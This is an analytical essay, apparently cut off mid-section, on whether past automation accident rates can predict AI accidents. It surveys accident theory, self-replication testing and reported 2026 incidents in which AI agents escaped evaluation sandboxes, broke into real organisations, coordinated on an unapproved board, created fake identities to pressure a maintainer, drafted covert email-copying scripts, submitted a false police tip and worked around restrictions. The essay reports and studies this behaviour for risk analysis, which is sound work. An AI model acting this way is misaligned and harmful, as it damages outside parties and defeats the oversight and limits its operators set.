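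The alignment researcher in the *Non-review* discussion thinks steady growth makes AI safer to study, because if time horizons quadruple every year, there will be many intermediate systems whose failures are serious enough to notice but too small to kill everyone. At that pace, time horizons would take about three and a half years to grow from one hour to one working month. METR's January figures suggested a doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would shorten this to less than two years. Engineers would then have fewer chances to find, understand and fix each new kind of failure.

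A steady increase in one quantity can also produce a sudden change in another. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* describes a pile of nuclear fuel in which little happens as people add material, until the pile reaches critical mass and a chain reaction starts. Some people expect a similar change once AI systems can improve themselves. If they are right, an accident rate measured before that point would be almost useless for predicting what happens after it.

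Yudkowsky and Soares use the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to argue that theory can make a sudden change manageable, and that AI developers lack such a theory. In "The Tale of Chicago Pile-1," from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe how the reactor's radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times. The physicists had predicted this in detail, and they knew where the margin lay between a controlled reaction and a runaway one, which was just over half a percent. The example supports the argument but doesn't show that AI has a similar threshold. An estimator who doubts that it does can replace the constant rate with one that changes with capability, which is harder to estimate but still uses the historical record.

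### Wide reach

Unlike a robot arm or an airliner, an AI agent with internet access has no obvious physical limit on the harm it can do, especially if it can copy itself to other computers.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on the skills this would take. *RepliBench* divides the process into 20 families of tasks, such as renting computers and setting up new copies. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. It struggled with cloud companies' identity checks and with keeping copies running, and the researchers concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat yet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, so the results are more useful as a list of obstacles than as a measure of current systems.

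To cause a catastrophe, an AI agent would need both wide reach and some way to do severe harm, such as control over dangerous equipment or the ability to persuade people to use it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike reached widely without causing a catastrophe. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. The failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, but the computers only stopped working, and staff could restart them.

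Missile warning systems also had wide reach, so reach separates AI agents from robots but not from all earlier automation. An estimator has to work out which limits apply to a particular agent and whether they would still work if the agent malfunctioned.

### A first failure that nobody can repair

Accident rates fall partly because people investigate accidents. Airliners now have a low accident rate because investigators learned from earlier crashes that killed thousands of people. If the first serious failure of a system kills everyone, or permanently ends human control, nobody can use that failure to make the next system safer. Yudkowsky made this claim in *AGI Ruin* and returned to it in *Irretrievability*, published in May 2026.

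*Irretrievability* gives the example of the Viking 1 lander. Its engineers couldn't reach the lander on Mars to repair it, so they had designed it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA lost it for good.

NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel vapours most likely leaked past a valve, built up over 11 months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had good physics, experience with earlier probes and plenty of money, but no test on Earth could have fully reproduced those 11 months. Yudkowsky concludes that statistical guarantees fail when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points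 out that a space agency can at least pay for another attempt.

Before regulators grounded the 737 MAX, its rate of fatal crashes was about a hundred times the average for the newest generation of jets. For a failure that nobody can learn from, the relevant base rate is how often new designs fail before their first repair, not how often mature designs fail. The MAX's crash rate overstates that figure because the MAX is a famous failure, and a fair estimate would also include all the new designs that had no early crashes.

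Extinction creates a further problem for the rule of three, because people can only observe a record in which humanity survived. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. The problem matters less for an AI catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity, because the survivors could record it.

The main objection is that new conditions don't always cause failure. A commenter in the *Non-review* discussion says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The alignment researcher there adds that AI will become more powerful in steps, so engineers will apply lessons from many past failures to a slightly harder case each time. If disaster still followed, it would come after humanity had missed many chances to prevent it.

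Yudkowsky replies to this kind of argument with the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built before the Second World War. German battalions crossed the border one after another, and France had many battles to learn from, but it fell before it could rebuild the line. It therefore had only one chance to get the whole defence right. The comparison shows that gradual change doesn't guarantee time to learn, but it can't show how much time AI developers will have. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes a similar point with a household example, in which people agree that selling paintings brings in money but disagree about whether it will cover the rent.

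Current failure rates could provide some evidence on this. One participant in the *Non-review* discussion would become more optimistic if developers could bring failures on safety tests close to zero with current models, since that is the easier problem. Another warns that developers might then treat falling rates as progress in themselves. This is a serious concern because a rate near zero could mean either that training fixed the problem or that the model recognises the tests.

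### Differences of kind and of degree

A difference is one of degree if an estimator can measure it and adjust the old accident rate to account for it. It is a difference in kind if no adjustment would work because the old record contains no information about the quantity being estimated.

By this standard, identical copies and rapid growth are differences of degree. The 737 MAX and the falling robot death rate show how to correct for them, although the corrections for AI would be much larger and less certain. Whether wide reach is a difference of degree or of kind depends on which record the estimator uses, because AI's reach differs in kind from a robot arm's but only in degree from a missile warning system's.

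Searching for ways around safeguards and recognising tests are harder to classify. Workers looked for ways around fences, and Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests, but in both cases people intended the evasion. If an AI agent can search for workarounds itself, a safeguard's record against passive machines doesn't show how well it will hold. That record may still be a reasonable guide if the agent searches poorly.

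A failure that nobody can repair differs in kind from one that can be repaired, but the difference comes from the size of the harm, not from learning. A nuclear war started by a faulty 46-cent chip would have been just as irreversible, and the chip wasn't even programmed. This weakens the claim that learned systems are unique, but it doesn't make historical accident rates any more useful for estimating the worst cases.

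The differences in search, copies and reach also reinforce each other. The 737 MAX had a fault shared across its fleet, but the software wasn't searching for anything and each crash had a limited death toll. Missile warning computers had enormous reach, but people checked their messages before acting. If one copy of an AI agent found a gap in a safeguard, every other copy could use the same gap before anyone repaired it. Correcting a base rate for each difference separately would miss this interaction, and none of the four automation records includes a case with all three.

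## The case that AI accidents continue the automation record

AI systems look much more like earlier automation when the comparison is between the conditions around the machines, such as how fast one fault leads to the next, who can stop it, and what pressure the staff are under. Researchers who study accidents compare these conditions more often than the machines themselves. The case against using the old accident rates rests on differences between the machines, such as an AI agent's ability to search for gaps in safeguards and recognise tests, which a robot arm lacks.

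### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply could not get through because staff had left two valves closed after maintenance. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they also thought the reactor had too much water when it was losing water, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small and familiar, but nobody had foreseen how they would combine.

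In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the operators don't expect or can't see. Tight coupling means that "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items", a definition Maas (2018) quotes from Perrow in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. It leaves operators no time to understand the unexpected interactions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over when a professor is ill. Railways are tightly coupled, but their faults mostly follow a familiar sequence, which Perrow called linear. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

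Perrow doubted that better management could solve this. People on the spot must be free to improvise when surprises occur, but tight coupling requires central control and instant obedience to a plan, and he thought no organisation could do both well.

The older automated systems differ on both dimensions. The placings below are rough judgments based on the accidents in each record.

| System | Interactions | Coupling |
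|---|---|---|
| Robot arm behind a fence | Mostly linear: it repeats one cycle | Loose: the next machine can usually wait |
| Trading algorithms | Complex: each reacts to prices that the others change | Tight: reactions take milliseconds |
| Autopilot | Complex: one bad sensor can affect several functions | Tight in flight, loose between aircraft |
| Air defence and missile warning | Complex: sensors, computers and crews can mislead one another | Tight: minutes or less to decide |
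| AI agent that needs approval for each action | Complex: its behaviour is hard to predict | Loose, if the person has time to check |
| AI agent acting directly on live systems | Complex, for the same reason | Tight |

The AI agent appears twice because its coupling depends on how a company uses it.

Perrow's theory fits much of the record. Most robot deaths involved one machine and one person, while the Flash Crash came from programs reacting to each other. The theory also explains how safeguards can cause accidents, since each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. The false alarm of June 1980 came from messages that NORAD sent to test its lines, and the robot in Michigan crushed its operator against a pole the company installed for safety. But these cases are not a strong test of the theory, because Perrow gave no objective measure of complexity or coupling, and it is easy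 to judge a system complex after a puzzling accident.

### The reply from high-reliability research

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, including US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These ran dangerous, tightly coupled operations for long periods with few major accidents. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), such organisations put safety first, train constantly, keep backups, and encourage staff to look for trouble. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma is to centralise goals and culture but let people on the spot make decisions. On a carrier, for example, a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop a landing.

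Airliners are good evidence for this view, since they are complex and tightly coupled but now rarely crash. That safety record took decades of learning from accidents, though, so it is weak evidence about how safe a new technology will be. Scott Sagan compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow's.

The two sides may partly be talking about different periods. Perrow claims that an accident is inevitable, but not that it will happen within any particular period. A system that averages one accident per 100 years has a 39% chance of at least one in 50 years, while a system that averages one per 10,000 years has a 0.5% chance. Both would eventually have an accident if they kept running, but most owners would retire the safer system long before then.

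Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile normal accident theory with high-reliability theory. In this account, an organisation begins with good procedures, and high-reliability theory describes it well. Staff then find quicker ways to work and drift from the written rules. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination that they can no longer achieve. Scott Snook developed this idea, called practical drift, from a 1994 accident in which US fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people.

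Sociologists call a related process the normalization of deviance. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how a practice that violates a safety norm comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. The concept comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. It complicates estimating risk from a safe record, because the rule of three assumes a fixed accident rate, and safe years can raise the rate by making people careless.

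### Where AI fits in Perrow's theory

Learned systems easily meet Perrow's first condition, because engineers can't reliably predict what a large neural network will do by inspecting it. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, give the example of machine translation. Older programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the output of each step before it reached the next. A single network now does the whole job, so engineers have no intermediate output to check. Maas adds that opacity hides near misses. If nobody knows what a near miss looks like inside an AI system, staff can't learn from it, and any count of near misses will be too low.

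The two papers disagree about coupling. In 2018, Maas considered many AI systems tightly coupled already, and thought it plausible that they were more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. They placed only future AI beside nuclear plants on Perrow's chart and expected no fatal risks soon.

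Maas and Bianchi and colleagues disagree partly because they had different systems in mind. Maas was most concerned with trading, cyberspace and the battlefield, where rivals compete on speed. Bianchi and colleagues wrote mainly about language models, which at the time mostly produced text for a person to read. Companies now let agents built on such models run commands on live systems, which makes the models' uses more tightly coupled than before. Maas also identified safer uses, such as advising courts on sentences, where the slow pace gives people time to notice mistakes.

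The number of accidents depends on how much a system is used as well as on how tightly its parts are coupled. Few organisations can build a reactor, but almost anyone can download an AI model, and Bianchi and colleagues argue that this spreads the possible points of failure around the world. They also point out that a model with the same error rate as a person makes more errors in a day if it works faster. If both make one mistake per 1,000 decisions, a clerk who makes 100 decisions a day will make a mistake about every ten days, while a program that makes 100,000 will make about 100 mistakes a day. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, think AI could cause more accidents than nuclear plants or the space shuttle because people will use it almost everywhere.

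Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a rating system. They rate the risk of a system accident, from low to catastrophic, by combining coupling and complexity. They rate potential damage separately, based on the energy a system controls and how well people understand the technology. A system that is very likely to fail in surprising ways is therefore not necessarily dangerous. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post hate speech in 2016, gets the highest rating for accident risk but a low one for damage.

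They also rate people's chances of intervening, which depend on how soon an output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they check it, and how easily they can correct it.

Williams and Yampolskiy then add four scales specific to AI: autonomy, complexity of goals, potential to escape confinement, and how easily people mistake the system for a human. Each runs from 0, for ordinary software, to 3, mostly for AI with human-level general intelligence. Level 2 includes systems that learn to pursue a goal by interacting with their environment, and from that level up they advise companies to take security measures as if the AI were a weak human adversary. At level 3 they recommend cutting the AI off from outside networks. Perrow's theory has no equivalent of this advice, because it explains accidents in systems such as nuclear plants, whose parts can interact badly but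 do not try to escape. By adding these scales, Williams and Yampolskiy accept that some of the claimed differences between AI and older machines are real.

The accuracy of the ratings depends on what the raters know. Williams and Yampolskiy give HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a 2 for escape potential with hindsight, but before the mission it would have scored 0 because its engineers said it was perfectly safe. They also estimate that the most damage a robot vacuum cleaner could do by moving around a home is about $200, although they note in a footnote that one got tangled in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor and paramedics had to free her.

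### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, explains accidents as failures of control. In her view, known as system safety, an accident happens when the people or programs controlling a process don't keep it within safe limits. They need a goal that includes those limits, the power to affect the process, a way to observe it, and an accurate model of how it behaves. The automation record contains failures of all four. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her ideas to AI.

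| What a controller needs | A case where it was missing |
|---|---|
| A goal with safety limits | The fund's algorithm in 2010 had a target for volume but no limit on price |
| Power to act | Knight Capital's $2 million limit could not stop an order |
| Observation | In 1980 NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending |
| An accurate model | On the Lion Air 737 MAX, MCAS relied on a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high |

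A learned system could fail in each of these ways too. System safety researchers therefore put less weight on the controller's inner workings than do people who expect AI accidents to differ from past automation accidents. An investigator can ask who set the system's limits, and who could see that it had passed them, without knowing how a neural network reached its answer.

Leveson also distinguishes safety from reliability. A part can reliably meet its specification and still be unsafe because the specification is wrong. She traced nearly all the serious software accidents of a twenty-year period to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. A system can also be safe even if one of its parts is unreliable. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. Some will be wrong, but pilots can check them against live measurements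 and are trained for sudden changes in the weather.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is not so new that engineers have to reinvent safety. They find the conditions that preceded past disasters, such as constant rush and a culture of "no bad news", throughout the technology industry. They cite Perrow, but their account fits awkwardly with his, because they consider it a misconception that disasters come from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Closer study, they argue, shows that people usually knew of the danger and the organisation did not act. For example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk from the rubber seals that failed on Challenger. If Kroll and colleagues are right, many of these accidents were avoidable, and the accident rate depends heavily on how organisations treat warnings.

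An essay on AIhub makes a similar argument about blame. If an AI agent deletes a company's live system, calling this "autonomous behavior" explains little, because people set the agent's permissions, designed its training and approved its use. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't show that those people could have predicted the deletion.

Leveson's method can even cover a controller with its own aims. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses it to list ways in which people could lose control of AI. In one, an agent has developed a separate goal of learning more from the internet and from agents in other systems. The paper classifies this as inadequate operation with a flawed process model, and a similar label could apply to an autopilot that misreads its situation. But the same remedies may not work equally well in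 both cases, because a limit that stops a mistaken controller may not stop one that looks for a way around it.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the broadest case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change society greatly because organisations had to change how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a system will have to work reliably on less critical tasks before a company lets it make important decisions, so one that badly misinterprets its instructions should fail on those tasks first. The paper recommends familiar methods of control, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes, and giving a system only the access it needs.

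Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a September 2025 guide to the essay that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. That November they published an essay with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do almost everything a person can do would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. Their disagreement is therefore narrower, since both teams expect continuity up to some level of capability but differ on how soon AI will pass it.

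The argument about deployment depends on companies waiting for proof before they deploy a system, but Maas expects competition to push them to use relatively untested ones. The argument also assumes that a system's good behaviour in minor roles predicts its behaviour in major ones. People who worry about AI recognising tests deny this.

Some people already advocate giving AI agents a dangerous role in keeping software running. Boris Tane has founded a company based on his proposal that AI agents should respond first when a company's software breaks down, and call a human engineer only if they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026) discusses this proposal in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He argues that such an agent is control automation, because keeping software running means monitoring its state and correcting it, much as an autopilot does with an aircraft.

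Hochstein expects the agents to repair many faults successfully, but eventually to make a complicated one worse by trying to fix it. Engineers will then have to work out both the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still intervening. He compares this with Air France 447 and the 737 MAX. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills without practice applies too.

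But Hochstein doesn't think agents are ordinary automation. He had watched OpenAI's talk about how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He concluded that agents can pursue a goal in ways no human would have expected, and that more advanced models will be harder to reason about. His essay therefore supports both sides, because the difficult handover is familiar from aviation but the behaviour that leads to it may not be.

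### Borrowing safety measures and borrowing rates

If AI accidents have the same causes as older ones, companies can reuse some of the older safety measures. A measure can transfer when it interrupts a mechanism that both systems share. An automatic limit on orders would have helped Knight Capital, and a limit on how many files an AI agent can delete works for the same reason.

Borrowing an accident rate requires much more. Suppose two systems have accidents only when a sensor gives a false reading and nobody catches it, so that

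accident rate = rate of false readings × chance that nobody catches one.

In an invented example, two systems each rely on one sensor, and an accident happens when the crew misses a false reading. The first system's sensor gives a false reading once in 10,000 hours and the crew misses one in 100 of these, so there is one accident per million hours. The second system's sensor gives a false reading once in 100 hours and the crew misses half, so there is one accident per 200 hours. A second sensor would help both systems, but someone who used the first system's accident rate for the second would underestimate its risk by a factor of 5,000.

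Boeing made this sort of comparison with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company told regulators that the good performance of a subsystem, MCAS, on the KC-46 military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it on the MAX. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, and the MAX's didn't. If a safe record didn't carry over between two aircraft from the same manufacturer, estimators should be very cautious about applying one from aircraft to AI agents.

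System safety also implies that anyone estimating AI risk should compare organisations at least as carefully as machines. The large gap in airline accident rates between regions supports this. An AI company that changes its software often and races its competitors may be more like Knight Capital than a major airline. That suggests a higher accident rate than aviation's, but one accident at Knight isn't enough to estimate the rate.

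Several supporters of continuity are wary of such numbers. Dobbe reports Leveson's view that these systems are not regular or random enough to study purely statistically. He also reports that they tend to drift towards higher risk, especially when organisations are cutting costs, so an old rate may be too low even for the same system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts Perrow's theory as a starting point, but requires an account of the relevant interactions before anyone applies it to a particular AI deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor reject any reference class for human extinction from AI.

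Some rates of human error from earlier automation can still apply to AI, because people do part of the work. Technicians will probably forget an installation step about as often with an AI agent as with a trading program, if the task and the checks are similar. Tired operators may also miss rare alarms about as often. An estimator can use these rates in a model of AI accidents without assuming that the overall accident rate is the same.

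### Why continuity need not reassure

The claim that AI resembles earlier technology is not necessarily reassuring, because Perrow expected some of that technology to cause catastrophes. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought serious accidents were inevitable and could kill too many people. Bianchi and colleagues present the same choice he did, between abandoning a technology and redesigning it, but say that abandoning AI is not an option.

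Dobbe is more pessimistic about general-purpose AI. He calls a safe version of it an oxymoron, because engineers can set safety limits only for a particular use and a general-purpose system is supposed to work for almost any use. He also applies to AI what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of materials limits how complicated a bridge can be, but software has no such limit, so engineers can keep adding to it until nobody understands what it should do.

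Maas, who sees AI accidents as normal accidents, warns that familiar cases such as factory robots could lead people to underestimate how often AI will fail and how far the damage will spread. So someone who thinks AI accidents continue the automation record still has to choose which part of that record to use. For the largest accidents, missile-warning systems are more relevant than factory robots.

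Arnold and Toner describe a fictional American missile defence system that mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for missile launches and fires interceptors without waiting for human approval. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and Chinese commanders order a strike because they believe they are under attack. The first mistake is almost the same as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, but this time no officer can reject it. The accident could start a nuclear war even though the AI doesn't deceive anyone or look for a way around its safeguards.

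## Testing both cases against incidents with AI agents

In 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly attacked real companies and people that nobody had told them to attack. The two cases make different predictions about how such accidents happen, so these incidents can test both. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, because none of the reported incidents killed anyone.

### What counts as a control incident

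*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains the nearest thing to an official definition. NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies that cover technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, released these voluntary guidelines on 16 October. The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order requires it, ExecutiveGov reports.

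They define a control incident as a significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that breaches its operator's explicit or implicit limits on task or oversight. The action need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This definition of a near miss is narrower than the usual one, since a breach that does no harm already counts as an incident.

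In one case OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts intended to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This was a control incident if writing the scripts was a significant action, and a near miss otherwise.

The definition leaves out actions that an attacker causes. If someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads, known as a prompt injection, the agencies treat the agent's resulting actions as instructed. They do the same for a model deliberately built with a backdoor. National Law Review explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This makes sense for studying agents, but the victim suffers the same harm either way. The definition also seems to leave out harmful mistakes within an agent's limits, such as deleting the wrong files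 when it has permission to delete files. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so for now a form submitted without permission and a break-in at a company each count as one incident.

Most older automation accidents would fall outside this definition even if the machines counted as agents. The robot in Michigan, the fund's selling algorithm and the 737 MAX software all did what people had specified. Knight Capital's router comes closest to meeting it, because it sent orders that nobody wanted and exceeded a $2 million limit. Counts of control incidents and robot deaths therefore measure different kinds of event.

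### Counts without exposure

Published counts of agent incidents vary widely. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), an executive at another security company wrote that four AI companies had disclosed roughly 30 accounts between July and October, and put the true number at over 80. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These counts cover different periods, and the last may include many events too minor to appear in the others.

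These counts can't be converted into base rates, because databases built from news and company disclosures record runs that went wrong, and only the companies know how many went right. The 59 incidents would imply a rate of about 1 in 17,000 if they came from a million comparable runs, but about 1 in 17 million if they came from a billion. Estimators can't calculate a separate rate for each model either, because only 12% of the disclosures in Manifold's list gave the exact model and version.

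A rising count of incidents may also mean that companies have started looking for them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden wave that summer, although the earliest incident Anthropic found had happened in January.

Databases can also preserve a company's first explanation after the company has changed it. The OECD incident monitor's entry on the Anthropic case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September. It lists three affected organisations and gives the cause as misconfigured test environments. Eight days later, Anthropic announced a fourth incident and revised its account of the cause.

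### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is valuable because it includes the total number of runs searched, so readers can calculate how often break-ins occurred. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations. It groups these six runs into three incidents.

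All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose website shared a name with the fictional target. The model took passwords and several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them owned by a security company. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

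### Ten runs in 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much higher rate in one evaluation in July. Seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' filters against misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs.

In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

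Seventeen of the 19 actions came from nine runs of Mythos 5, and the other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The intervals in the table cover only chance variation.

| Record | Affected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, counting runs | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Anthropic, counting incidents | 3 of 141,006 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
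| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, because they assume that runs are independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs repeated the same exercise and attacked the same company. In AISI's evaluation, one agent posted public messages offering to collaborate and left behind accounts that later agents found and reused, so one bad run made others more likely.

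### Why the gap is not a difference between models

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, a gap too large to be explained by chance. The choice of models can't explain it either, because Mythos 5 appears in both records. Missing filters don't explain it, since Anthropic's models also ran without the usual protections against misuse.

Much of the gap probably comes from the denominators. Anthropic's 141,006 runs covered many exercises, and most may have given the model no reason to look for the internet. AISI's 122 runs all involved one hard challenge on two simulated networks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear to the agent to have no solution within the rules. If Anthropic ran the exercise with the shared company name 100 times (an invented figure), the rate for that exercise would be 4%, within AISI's interval.

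The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. Under Anthropic's rule, AISI's count would be lower, perhaps zero. AISI also checked its small set of runs more thoroughly, combining automated scans with expert reading, whereas Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed some runs.

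A later experiment by Anthropic shows how strongly the setting affects the rate. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Because all three models were given the same exercise, comparing their results is a much better way to compare models than comparing AISI's figures with Anthropic's.

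Neither record shows how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* argues that cybersecurity evaluations are unusually likely to produce it, because they reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring its customers, but the argument is plausible. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

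### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger incident prompted these reviews. OpenAI was running agents through a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment that should have been sealed off. The agents escaped and compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its systems on 19 July.

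METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The harm included unauthorised access to a company's live systems. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

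In its technical report, OpenAI called the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Both explanations trace the attack to the assigned task or its scoring, and neither suggests that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face.

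Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but the agents were reading each other's messages, so this was closer to one event than to 700, much as the 300 securities that collapsed on 6 May 2010 belonged to one crash. The 58% share is therefore not an estimate of an agent's chance of joining an attack. The useful rate is the share of comparable evaluations that end in such an attack, which can't be calculated from the number of agents in one evaluation.

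### New incidents and revised counts

Anthropic revised its count on 9 September. Its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. That run brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. It was not among the original 141,006, so adding it to the numerator alone would be wrong.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found no further incidents of similar severity. Seven runs in 9.2 million transcripts is 1 in 1.3 million, and seven in 481 million is 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower than the original 1 in 23,500 because most of the added transcripts came from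 work in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible, not because any model had become safer.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. This was a control incident only if "do not lie to the police" was an implicit limit, and most people would say it was. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

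Anthropic described most of the cases in that report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The false tip is a milder failure than a break-in, but it came from a small model that was not doing a hacking exercise.

In another case, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. They sent more than 36,000 requests to a test address in three hours, according to a second-hand Russian account, andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Nobody had told the agents to break in, so their actions may count as uninstructed, but the instruction never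 to stop makes this poor evidence about how agents behave by default.

METR is investigating Anthropic's four incidents under an agreement that initially ran for eight weeks. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is separate from that investigation and covers how the company uses AI to speed up its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

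### Late detection as a reporting bias

Operators often took weeks or months to notice what their agents had done.

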